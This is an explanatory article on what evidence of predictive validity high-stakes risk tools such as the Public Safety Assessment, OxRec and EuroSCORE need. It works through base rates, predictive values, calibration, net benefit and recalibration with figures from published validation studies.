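# What evidence of predictive validity to require before a high-stakes algorithm is deployed

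## What a predictive tool does and what it means to validate one

A predictive tool uses recorded facts about a person to estimate what that person will do or what will happen to them. Courts use such tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to return for trial, and heart surgeons use them to estimate how likely a patient is to die in hospital. Prisons, employers and welfare agencies use them too. Some are computer programs and others would fit on a sheet of paper, but in every case somebody acts on the estimate before the outcome has happened. Predictive validity is how well a tool's score forecasts the outcome for the people and the use in question, and validation means measuring it.

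### From recorded facts to a decision

Suppose a court has to decide whether to release a 21-year-old man, arrested for theft, until his trial. He already has another case pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. Many American courts score such defendants with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula that uses nine items in a person's record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that helps courts use the tool, prints the formula in full. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. His total of 7 out of a possible 13 converts to a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. A separate sum gives him a 4 out of 6 for the risk of missing court. A third, for the risk of arrest for a violent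 offence, gives him 2 points, below the 4 needed to raise a "violence flag".

The court still needs to know what to do with scores of 5 and 4. *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2022) advises each jurisdiction to draw up its own matrix, a grid that matches scores to conditions of release, and to leave detention out of it. The grid in Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, has five levels. The lowest carries no conditions, and the highest requires a weekly phone call and possibly a monthly visit in person. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) describes how staff look up the two scores, find the level and send a recommendation to the judge, who decides. Judges there use the scores only to set how closely to monitor the people they release, not to choose between jail and release.

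Errors can enter at any step. A clerk can overlook a conviction, the formula can give an item too much weight, the county can make its grid too strict, and the judge can ignore the recommendation. A validation study examines little besides the link between score and outcome. Lovins and Magnuson, for example, deliberately left the county's monitoring decisions out of theirs.

### A century of scores

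The method goes back to parole decisions in the 1920s. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, credits the idea to a 1923 paper by Hornell Hart, who proposed scoring candidates for parole and working out the violation rate at each score. Ernest Burgess applied it in 1928 to the records of 3,000 men from three Illinois prisons. He compared them on 21 items, such as type of offence and nationality, and gave a man one point for each item on which men in his category had violated parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of those with 2 to 4 points.

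Illinois used the tool for decades. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) identify it as the first such tool that a parole system adopted. They trace these scores to the belief that an inferior class of people, tainted from birth, committed most crime, and that parole boards had to distinguish them from people who could be reformed. They don't think these origins alone are enough to condemn today's tools.

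According to Schuessler, Michael Hakeem checked a 1938 Illinois parole prediction table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found violation rates about 13 percent lower, on average, than predicted. Lloyd Ohlin found the same drift in a larger sample and proposed updating the table each year with the latest results. Statisticians now call this recalibration, which means adjusting the predicted probabilities to a new population without rebuilding the model.

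Later tools kept much the same principle but changed the inputs. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*, a US Justice Department guide, describes a move from fixed factors, such as past convictions, towards changeable ones, such as attitudes. Static-99R, a ten-item form for estimating sexual reoffending, relies mostly on fixed factors. The LSI-R, a scored questionnaire from the 1990s that many prison and probation services use, includes both. COMPAS is a commercial product whose maker, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. OxRec, from the University of Oxford, gives a probability of violent reoffending after release from prison.

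Machine learning, in which a computer finds the formula by fitting many versions to past data, is rarer in this field than the public debate suggests. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could find only one working example in crime risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The board began using such forecasts in 2013, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, can now estimate risk from case notes without a fixed list of items.

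### The basic measures, on 1,000 people

Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two court districts in New Mexico. Scaled down to 1,000 people, their results for the new-arrest score look like this:

| New-arrest score | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 17 | 195 | 8% |
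| 2 | 260 | 32 | 228 | 12% |
| 3 | 199 | 40 | 159 | 20% |
| 4 | 178 | 50 | 128 | 28% |
| 5 | 80 | 27 | 53 | 34% |
| 6 | 71 | 29 | 42 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 195 | 805 | 19.5% |

The outcome is the event the tool forecasts, here any new arrest or criminal charge. The follow-up period is the time over which the researchers count outcomes. In New Mexico it ran from release until the case closed, 114 days on average, so people whose cases took longer had more time to be rearrested. The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome within the follow-up period, which is 19.5% in this table.

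Severson and colleagues describe their sample as people released before trial, yet they list only 83% of the cases as released, which could affect all these numbers. If the rest stayed in jail throughout, they could not have been newly arrested, and the true rates among released people are higher. Every such study has a related gap, known as selective labels, because outcomes exist only for people whose earlier treatment made those outcomes possible.

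To act on scores, a court needs a threshold, the score at or above which it treats a person differently. Suppose it flags everyone who scores 5 or 6. Of these 151 people, 56 are rearrested.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags: 56 of 195, or 29%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it leaves alone: 710 of 805, or 88%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome: 56 of 151, or 37%. This figure depends heavily on the base rate.
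- Accuracy, the share of all calls that turn out right, is 766 of 1,000.

Lowering the threshold to 4 raises sensitivity to 54%, because the court now catches 106 of the 195. Specificity falls to 72%, and the flagged group more than doubles to 329 people, two thirds of whom will not be rearrested. Statistics can't settle which threshold to use, because the choice depends on how bad it is to restrict somebody needlessly compared with missing somebody who reoffends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call this choice normative.

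Accuracy is the least useful measure, though it is the one a lay reader would look at first. A court that flagged nobody would be right about 805 people in 1,000, which is more accurate than the PSA at either threshold. The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. The Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* gives the example of a crime that 1% of people commit, for which a model that predicts nobody will commit it is 99% accurate.

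Researchers therefore usually report discrimination, the ability to separate people who have the outcome from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which medical writers also call the c-statistic. In random pairs of one rearrested person and one other person from the table, the rearrested person has the higher score 60% of the time and the lower score 24% of the time, and the two tie in the remaining 17% or so. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.68, which matches the 0.678 that Severson and colleagues computed from the full data. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The AUC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing tools, but it doesn't measure what a court deals with in practice, which is how many people are flagged and what share of them are false alarms.

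### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 40%, about 40 should have the outcome. Discrimination does not guarantee calibration. Suppose a vendor's software showed twice the true risk next to each PSA score, from 16% for a score of 1 to 81% for a score of 6. The order of the people would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.68, but the software would predict 390 rearrests where 195 occur. A judge would see a 56% risk for a defendant with a score of 4 and conclude that a new arrest was more likely than not, when the true risk is 28%.

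EuroSCORE estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after cardiac surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites data on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the model predicted 7.6% on average. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so anyone who checked only the AUC would have missed that the model now overstated the risk almost threefold.

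The PSA gives no percentages, but people infer them from its scores. In New Mexico, 40% of defendants who scored a 6 were rearrested, compared with 32% in Multnomah County, Oregon, where the AUC was similar (0.658). Some of the gap may arise because Oregon's figure counts only new jail bookings while New Mexico's also counts charges, and because the New Mexico cases were all felonies. Whatever the cause, a judge who moved from one place to the other would be wrong to assume that a 6 meant the same rearrest rate.

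### Internal, external and local validation

A tool's development sample is the set of people whose data were used to build it. For the PSA, this was about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions. A tool nearly always does well on its own development sample because its formula fits chance patterns in that sample as well as real ones, which statisticians call overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, modelled deaths among trauma patients with fourteen variables, ten of them pure noise. Built on all 20,207 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.815. When they rebuilt it on small subsets and tested each version on the subset used to build it, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

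Internal validation corrects for this within the same population. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?* explains the method most common in criminal justice, in which a researcher with records on 1,000 past defendants builds the tool on a random 500 and tests it on the rest. Collins and colleagues generally advise against this method because it wastes data and researchers may be tempted to keep splitting until they like the answer. They prefer resampling. In bootstrapping, which is one form of resampling, the researcher draws a new sample from the original data, with repeats allowed, rebuilds the model on it, and compares the model's performance on that sample with its performance on the original data. The average drop over many rounds estimates how much the first result overstated the model's performance, and the researcher subtracts it from that result.

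External validation tests the finished tool on people from another place or time. Its most demanding form is local validation, which tests the tool on the deployer's own population with the deployer's staff, data and software. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool, as distinct from its developer. A deployer can score old cases whose outcomes are already known. It can also compute scores on live cases without showing them to decision makers, which is called silent running. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before any model goes into use, and regard a single external study as a snapshot of one setting at one time.

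### Validated for whom, for what outcome and for what use

Developers and agencies often describe a tool simply as "validated", which can mean very little. California's law on pretrial tools, quoted in Sonoma County (2023), defines "validate" as measuring a tool's accuracy and reliability, along with any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. The definition sets no minimum standard, so a tool could do badly on every measure and still meet it. Researchers' verbal ratings of AUCs don't provide a standard either, because they are inconsistent. Lovins and Magnuson rate the PSA's AUC of 0.619 for missed court dates among women as acceptable evidence, but the same figure counts as poor on the scale that Severson and colleagues use.

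The PSA's results in Multnomah County show why a claim that a tool is valid should specify the people, the outcome and the use. The tool's AUC for new arrests was 0.634 in misdemeanor cases and 0.592 in felony cases. There were too few Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander defendants to test, and Lovins and Magnuson warn against drawing any conclusion about them. Defendants with the violence flag were rearrested for violence more often than the others, 10.1% against 5.8%, but the flag's AUC was 0.524, barely better than chance. The county had kept the flag out of its reports to judges from the start. Its judges use the scores only to set monitoring, so the study is weak evidence for using them to decide detention, where a false alarm does far more harm than an extra phone call.

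Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research tells courts to validate the PSA before use or, failing that, after one year. It lists validation as a best practice but automated scoring as a core requirement. Multnomah County started using the tool in June 2023 and completed 34,920 assessments before the validation was published in January 2026. New Mexico began spreading it beyond its first county in about 2020, and by the time of the 2025 study only two of six districts had jail and court records good enough to test it. The results for the main scores were tolerable in both places, but neither court system had them when it started using the tool.

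The practical question is who must show what evidence to whom before a tool affects people. The developer knows how the tool works and the deployer holds the local records, but a regulator or court may get neither kind of information unless somebody has a duty to provide it.

Criminal justice is the natural place to look for an answer because it has a century of predictive tools, researchers have repeatedly tested several of them in new places, and outcomes are routinely recorded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose criminal justice as their focal case because a missed hearing or a new offence is a fairly clear benchmark, unlike the correctness of a legal opinion. The records are still imperfect, since an arrest is not the same as a crime.

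The lessons should carry over best to other tools that apply a fixed formula to a short list of facts, such as many hospital scores, and less well to newer systems. Anyone can recompute a PSA score by hand and confirm that the tool used in court is the one researchers tested. That check isn't possible for a system that works from free text, and if its supplier updates it every few months, the validation study may describe a version no longer in use.

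## How the base rate limits what a score can say about a person

When a prisoner scores above the threshold, a parole board wants to know how likely that prisoner is to reoffend. This probability is the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate of reoffending as well as on the tool. Sensitivity and specificity are not enough to determine it, because they measure only how often the tool correctly classifies people who reoffend and people who do not.

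### From sensitivity to predictive value

A study in Tajikistan tested OxRec, the Oxford tool for predicting violent reoffending, on 970 people released from two prisons. Within a year, 144 of them (15%) had returned to prison for a violent crime. OxRec came from Swedish data and at first underestimated the risk, so the researchers adjusted it to the Tajik results. At a threshold of 15% predicted risk, the adjusted version had a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 65% and a positive predictive value of 23%. These figures are probably slightly too high because the researchers measured them on the same people they had used for the adjustment.

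The 23% follows from the other numbers. Of 1,000 such people, 150 reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of them, which is 90. The other 850 do not reoffend, but the tool flags 35% of them anyway, about 298. It has flagged 388 people to find 90, and 90 out of 388 is 23%. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of University of Minnesota lecture slides, gives the general formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

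Keeping the sensitivity and specificity from Tajikistan and changing only the base rate gives these results for 1,000 people:

| Base rate | Flagged, reoffend | Flagged, do not reoffend | Positive predictive value | People flagged per true case | Reoffending among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 | 340 | 5% | 20 | 2% |
| 15% | 90 | 298 | 23% | 4.3 | 10% |
| 40% | 240 | 210 | 53% | 1.9 | 29% |

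The tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in all three rows, but a flagged person's chance of violence is 1 in 20 in one population and better than even in another. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also shift somewhat between populations, so the table shows what would happen if they stayed constant and is not a forecast for any real prison.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A flag from this tool multiplies a person's odds of reoffending by its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate (0.60 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.7), whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 15%, the flag raises the odds from 0.18 to 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. For half of the flagged people to reoffend, a flag would have to multiply the odds by 5.7 at a base rate of 15% and by 32 at a base rate of 3%. If sensitivity stayed at 60%, specificity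 would have to be 89% in the first population and 98% in the second.

Base rates as low as 3% are realistic, and they can be lower still among psychiatric patients. *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool called OxMIV, built from the records of 75,158 Swedes with schizophrenia-type or bipolar disorders. According to *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, a study of offenders with psychosis, OxMIV had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 94%, far better than OxRec's specificity in Tajikistan. Its positive predictive value was only 11%. Those figures imply a base rate of about 1.2%. Of 1,000 patients, 12 would commit a violent crime, and the tool would flag 7 of them along with 59 others who would not.

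The base rate also depends on how long researchers follow people. More people reoffend in five years than in one, so a longer follow-up usually raises the positive predictive value even if the tool is no better. A developer who quotes a five-year figure for a decision about the next six months overstates the chance that a flagged person will reoffend in that time.

### The same pattern in 73 samples

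The best-known collection of predictive values in this field is *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), a review in the medical journal BMJ. It pooled tests of nine widely used tools, including the LSI-R and the original Static-99. The tests covered 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,827 people according to the full title and 24,847 according to the text. The review counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. The predictive values and base rates below are medians across samples.

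| | Violent offending | Sexual offending | Any offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 32% | 17% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| Specificity | 36% | 34% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| Share of unflagged people who did not offend | 91% | 93% | 76% |

The tools for violent and for sexual offending had almost the same sensitivity and specificity, but a flag for violence was correct nearly twice as often. The difference in base rates explains almost all of the gap. With a base rate of 17%, the violence tools' sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 23%, the same as the review found for sexual offending.

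Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using such tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release. They thought the tools were better suited to screening out people at low risk, since about nine in ten of those rated low risk for violence did not go on to be violent. That figure should be compared with the base rate, because 68% of the people in a typical violence sample were not violent. The tools also gave a moderate or high rating to 64% of those who committed no violence.

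The review also reported a "number needed to detain" of two, meaning that detaining two flagged people would prevent one violent offence. This is the same as the number flagged per true case, and it is optimistic as a guide to policy because it assumes that both people stay locked up for the whole follow-up period, which averaged 39 months in the violence samples. The studies date from before 2011 and provide little evidence about any tool on sale today, but the same arithmetic still applies.

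### Accuracy and the test that Meehl and Rosen set

Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test clinics use to classify patients is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. The PSA fails that standard on the New Mexico figures. OxRec fails it in Tajikistan, where it is right 64% of the time and a board that flagged nobody would be right 85% of the time.

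A tool is more accurate than flagging nobody only if more than half of its flags are correct, meaning that its positive predictive value exceeds 50%. Each correct flag removes an error, and each false alarm adds one. With its Tajik figures, OxRec would meet that condition only where the base rate was above about 37%.

Meehl and Rosen complained that test studies "virtually never reported" base rates, so readers could not tell which tests passed. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a 1993 psychology paper, reports that Meehl and Rosen also saw colleagues treat a test's sensitivity as the chance that a positive result was right. Nearly sixty years after Meehl and Rosen, Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014), in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, still described the rates of violence among people whom tools rated high risk as "uncertain and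 frequently unreported".

Counting correct decisions has a serious weakness because it treats a missed offender and a false alarm as equally bad. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, on 1,881 people released in 2019. Of these, 29% returned to prison for a new crime. RisCanvi was right about 71.5% of the people, while flagging nobody would have been right about 71%. It flagged so few people that it missed 84% of those who returned. A machine-learning model trained on newer data was right only 63.6% of the time, but it missed just 12% of those who returned.

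The old system is more accurate. Per 1,000 releases, the new model correctly flags 209 more people who return to prison, but it also wrongly flags 294 more who do not. Anyone choosing between the two has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional person correctly flagged.

### Net benefit and the threshold

Net benefit puts that exchange rate into the calculation. It is the standard measure in decision curve analysis, a method that medical statisticians devised for judging whether a prediction model is useful. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) sets out the definition, in which t is the threshold probability:

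net benefit = true positives per person − false positives per person × t ÷ (1 − t)

The last term is the threshold odds. A deployer that acts at a risk of 15% or more has odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.18, so it will accept up to 5.7 false alarms for each true case. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes the result as the "effective" fraction of true positives. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero.

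With the Tajik figures and a base rate of 15%, there are 0.09 true positives and 0.298 false positives per person scored. The net benefit is 0.09 − 0.298 × 0.18, or about +0.04, which is equivalent to finding roughly 38 reoffenders per 1,000 people with no false positives. At a base rate of 3%, the same calculation gives about −0.04, so the deployer would do better to ignore the scores. As the earlier table shows, flagged people then have a 5% risk of reoffending, below the 15% the deployer requires to justify acting.

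A high base rate can also make a tool useless. At a base rate of 40%, the tool's net benefit is +0.20, but acting on everybody would give +0.29. Among the people the tool leaves unflagged, 29% reoffend, well above the deployer's 15% threshold. With this sensitivity, specificity and threshold, the tool is more useful than acting on everybody or on nobody only where the base rate lies between about 9% and 22%. A deployer outside that range could adjust the predicted probabilities to its own population, which would change who lands above 15%, and then test again.

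One way to set the threshold is to maximise sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject this method because it assumes that false positives and false negatives matter equally. In their example of ovarian tumours, surgeons often operate more extensively if the risk of cancer is 10% or higher. That threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that treats a cancer. Clinicians surveyed in several countries gave acceptable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend reporting net benefit, with a curve that shows it across the plausible thresholds.

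A surgical patient would be harmed by either mistake, so the patient can be asked which one they would rather risk. A parole board's false alarms harm prisoners and its misses harm other people, so no single person can weigh the two. Fazel and colleagues call the balance primarily a political consideration. It also depends on what the score is used to decide. OxRec's developers meant it to direct people leaving prison towards treatment for addiction and mental illness, and offering treatment to 5.7 people who don't need it for every one who does may be quite reasonable. Keeping 5.7 harmless people in prison for every dangerous one is harder to justify, so a threshold chosen for treatment can't simply be reused for detention.

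Deployers make this judgement even when they don't write it down. A court that flags defendants who score 5 or 6 on the PSA is treating New Mexico's 34% rearrest rate at a score of 5 as high enough to act on and the 28% rate at a score of 4 as too low. In effect, it accepts 1.9 false alarms per true case but not 2.6. In Catalonia, the additional true cases the new model catches are worth its additional false alarms only to a deployer whose threshold is below about 42%. A tool's developer can't know what will happen to the people it flags, so the deployer has to state the threshold and defend it.

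### Can a group figure describe one person?

Some critics argue that even a correct predictive value tells a court nothing about the individual in front of it. The psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke made that case in 2007 using the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a 12-item form that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Imrey and Dawid (2015) describe the psychologists' calculations in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 people committed further violence. The critics calculated a 95% confidence interval for the group, a range that allows for chance variation in a sample of that size, of 27% to 44%. Their interval for one member of the group was 3% to 91%, and they concluded that the results for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

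They had produced the second interval by entering a sample size of 1 instead of 116 in the usual formula for a proportion. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that the formula then means nothing, since the 35% came from 116 people. With the sample size fixed at 1, the interval is always between 79 and 89 percentage points wide, even if the category had contained a million people, so it cannot measure how precise the evidence is.

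Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, challenges the critics' example of a card game in which the player loses only if the dealer turns up a diamond. For a single deal, the critics gave the player's 75% chance of winning an interval of 12% to 99%. But the chance is exactly 75%, and a sensible player would bet on that basis, even though nobody can be confident of winning one deal. Similarly, a court needs to judge only which side of the threshold the risk falls on, not predict what the person will do. If a board acts at 15%, the whole group interval of 27% to 44% lies above the threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If it acts at 40%, the true rate could lie on either side, and Mossman and Sellke advise using the best estimate anyway.

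Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, answered that people use these tools to make life-and-death decisions about individuals, so the precision of individual estimates matters. Hart and Cooke (2013), in *Another Look at the (Im-)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, tried again with a standard regression model, which avoids the misused formula. The intervals for individuals were again so wide that those for low-risk and high-risk men overlapped almost completely. But they built the model on only 90 sex offenders, and a sample that small would give wide intervals for almost any tool.

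The critics were wrong about the mathematics. Imrey and Dawid point out that a group's risk is the average of its members' risks, so it is the right figure for a person when the court knows only which group they belong to. They take no position on whether courts should use the tools.

Courts usually know more about a person than his risk score, and that information places him in other groups with their own rearrest rates. The 21-year-old with a PSA score of 5 belongs to a group with a 34% rearrest rate in New Mexico, but he also belongs to the group of young men accused of theft and to the group of people with his job or his address. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these rates the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) documents that valid medical tools can give the same patient very different risks,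 and suggests that a person has no single "true" risk.

### Equally good models, different answers

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much one person's risk estimate depends on the choice of model. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was cancerous, then applied all of them to the same 100 patients. The models varied in their statistical method, in how they defined the inputs and in which of three hospitals supplied the data. Their average AUC was excellent, at 0.92 to 0.93. For a typical patient, however, the middle 95% of the estimates spanned 39 percentage points, even when each model was trained on 10,000 cases. At the usual 10% threshold, an average of 11% of the models led to a different decision from the majority.

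When Barreñada and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied only the random sample, increasing the training set from 400 to 10,000 cases cut the typical spread from 22 points to 4. More data hardly reduced the spread that came from the designers' choices. A deployer normally sees only the finished model, not the alternatives, so an ordinary validation study would not reveal this spread.

Singh and Castillo found a milder version of it among prisoners. They built 78 points formulas for Catalonia with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two formulas picked at random agreed about a given prisoner 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. For the other 30% or so, more than 500 people, the rating depended on which formula the prison service chose. Most of them were close to the threshold. Earlier work on COMPAS found more disagreement.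 The Catalan formulas probably agree more because the researchers also required every formula to treat groups alike and to lower the score when a prisoner made progress.

The proposed remedy is to give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the formulas produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with a single formula of the same type, this cut false alarms from 43% to 28% of the prisoners who did not return to prison, but raised misses from 17% to 31% of those who did. The choice is defensible, but it shifts the balance between the two errors just as a higher threshold would, so it needs the same open justification.

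Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can be worth using if it improves decisions on average, provided that it informs clinicians rather than dictating to them. This argument is persuasive for treatment, where the next patient might benefit from the same policy, but weaker for detention, since a prisoner kept inside because of an arbitrary rating gets little from the average improvement.

### What a deployer should have to show

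A deployer should have to present results at the threshold it uses and at its own base rate. This is a proposal drawn from the evidence above, not a summary of existing rules. An AUC does not meet it, and neither does a positive predictive value from the developer's study. The deployer would report, for every 1,000 of its own cases:

- how many people the tool flags, how many of those have the outcome, and how many people with the outcome it misses
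- the outcome and the follow-up period, which should match the decision
- the threshold, what happens to people above it, and how many false alarms the deployer accepts per true case, with reasons
- net benefit over a range of defensible thresholds, compared with acting on nobody and on everybody
- where the developer or deployer has tried similarly accurate models, the share of people whose rating would change.

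Before any local study, a deployer that knows its base rate can use the published sensitivity and specificity to calculate a projected positive predictive value. If that value falls below the threshold, as it does for OxRec's Tajik figures at a base rate of 3%, the deployer should not proceed with the tool without new evidence. Even if the value meets the threshold, local outcomes are still needed to show that the tool works.

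When an outcome is rare, a local study needs to follow many more people to estimate sensitivity precisely. In Tajikistan, 144 of 970 people reoffended, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 52% to 68%. At a base rate of 3%, only about 29 of the 970 would have reoffended, and the interval would have extended roughly 18 points on either side of 60%. To see 144 reoffenders at that rate, the deployer would need to follow about 4,800 people.

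## Why predicted probabilities go wrong in a new place, group or year

A deployer that acts on everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more assumes that the outcome will occur in about 15 of every 100 people given a 15% risk, but the actual rate is often different. Researchers had to correct OxRec's probabilities in Tajikistan, the Netherlands and England, and by 2011 EuroSCORE was predicting almost three times as many surgical deaths as occurred. In each case the tool still ranked people by risk reasonably well, so a good AUC did not reveal the error.

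### Three measures of calibration

Suppose a tool predicts a 10% risk of reoffending for each of 100 prisoners and a 50% risk for each of another 100. Later, 20 people in the lower-risk group and 40 in the higher-risk group reoffend.

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number the tool predicted, which is the sum of all the predicted probabilities. Here the tool predicted 10 + 50 = 60 and 60 people reoffended, so the ratio is a perfect 1. But the tool predicted half the actual risk for one group and too high a risk for the other, and the ratio doesn't show these errors because they cancel out.

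The calibration slope measures whether the differences between people's predictions are the right size. It is the slope of a line fitted to relate the logarithm of the actual odds to the logarithm of the predicted odds, and ideally it is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is the usual result of overfitting, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together. In the example the slope is about 0.45, which shows an error that the ratio did not. However, the slope does not detect a uniform error, so it would still be 1 if everybody's true odds were half the predicted odds.

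The calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted probability across the whole range. A perfectly calibrated tool follows the diagonal. In the example, the curve would lie above the diagonal at 10% and below it at 50%, which shows where the errors are and how large they are. The curve needs more data than the other two measures, and its upper end is often unreliable because few people have very high scores. Analysts tend to judge the curve by eye, so they can disagree about whether it is good enough.

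None of the three reveals errors that cancel out between groups of people. If a tool overstates risk for half of a prison's inmates and understates it equally for the other half, all three can look perfect for the prison as a whole.

### Correcting for a different base rate

The simplest cause of miscalibration is a change in how common the outcome is. If nothing else differs between the old population and the new one, a short formula corrects every prediction:

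new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

If a tool built where 40% of people reoffend is used where 20% do, the formula lowers a prediction of 30% to about 14%. The original prediction has odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. The base-rate odds fall from 0.67 to 0.25, so the formula multiplies 0.43 by 0.375, the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. This gives odds of 0.16, which is a probability of about 14%.

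The formula works because a predicted risk combines the base rate with evidence about the person. This person's record lowered the odds of reoffending to 0.64 times the base-rate odds. If the record is equally informative in the new place, the lower base-rate odds there are also multiplied by 0.64.

That condition often fails, most commonly because the mix of people is different. For example, a prison might have equal numbers of young men, with a 60% risk, and older men, with a 20% risk, so its base rate is 40%. A second prison with the same risks by age but three older men for every young one has a base rate of 30%. A tool that already accounts for age is right in both prisons. Applying the formula because the base rate had dropped would wrongly cut the young men's predicted risk from 60% to 49%.

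The observed-to-expected ratio distinguishes these cases. In the second prison, the tool predicts an average risk of 30% and 30% of the men reoffend, so the ratio is 1 and no correction is needed. Analysts therefore normally re-estimate a tool's baseline from local outcomes, which accounts for the local mix, rather than comparing two published base rates. The formula is still useful for a rough projection before local outcomes exist.

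### When the predictors or the definitions change

A predictor can be weaker in one place than in another. If all of a model's predictors weaken in about the same proportion, an analyst can correct the calibration slope by multiplying every weight by the same number. This counts as recalibration because the predictors keep their relative importance and the ranking of people stays the same.

Recalibration fails when individual predictors relate differently to the outcome in the new setting. The VRAG counts a diagnosis of schizophrenia as lowering the risk of violence, while later research has linked psychotic illness to more reoffending. Multiplying all the weights by one number can shrink that item's weight but cannot reverse its sign without reversing all the others. The analyst has to refit the model by estimating the weights again from new data. Refitting is also the only one of these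 remedies that can raise a poor AUC, because changing the baseline or applying one positive multiplier leaves everyone ranked in the same order.

The definition of an input can change even when the formula stays the same. The US federal prison system scores prisoners' risk of reoffending with a points formula called PATTERN. Enrolment in a high school equivalency course takes one point off a man's score for general reoffending and three points off a woman's. The developers did not count people on the waiting list as enrolled, but the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) notes that the prison system does. As a result, some people on the waiting list have lower scores than the validated version would give them.

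Any of these changes can also happen over time in the same place. Crime rates change, prisons take in different people, and police forces change whom they arrest. A tool that was well calibrated in its first year can therefore become poorly calibrated even though its code and documentation stay the same.

### OxRec in the Netherlands and England

OxRec's developers built it using data on Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009. They then tested it on all 9,072 people who were released from Dutch prisons in 2011 and 2012 and had been assessed for risk, and on 6,329 people on probation. Its AUC for violent reoffending within two years was 0.76 in a separate Swedish sample and 0.68 among the Dutch prisoners.

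The unadjusted predictions were much too high, because 16% of the Dutch prisoners reoffended violently within two years, compared with 21% in Sweden. The gap was wider for people on probation. The researchers followed steps they had set out in a protocol before analysing the data. They tested the original formula, then changed its baseline, then applied one multiplier to all the weights. They would have re-estimated individual weights if these steps had failed, but did not need to. The updated tool predicted the right total number of offences for every outcome in both groups.

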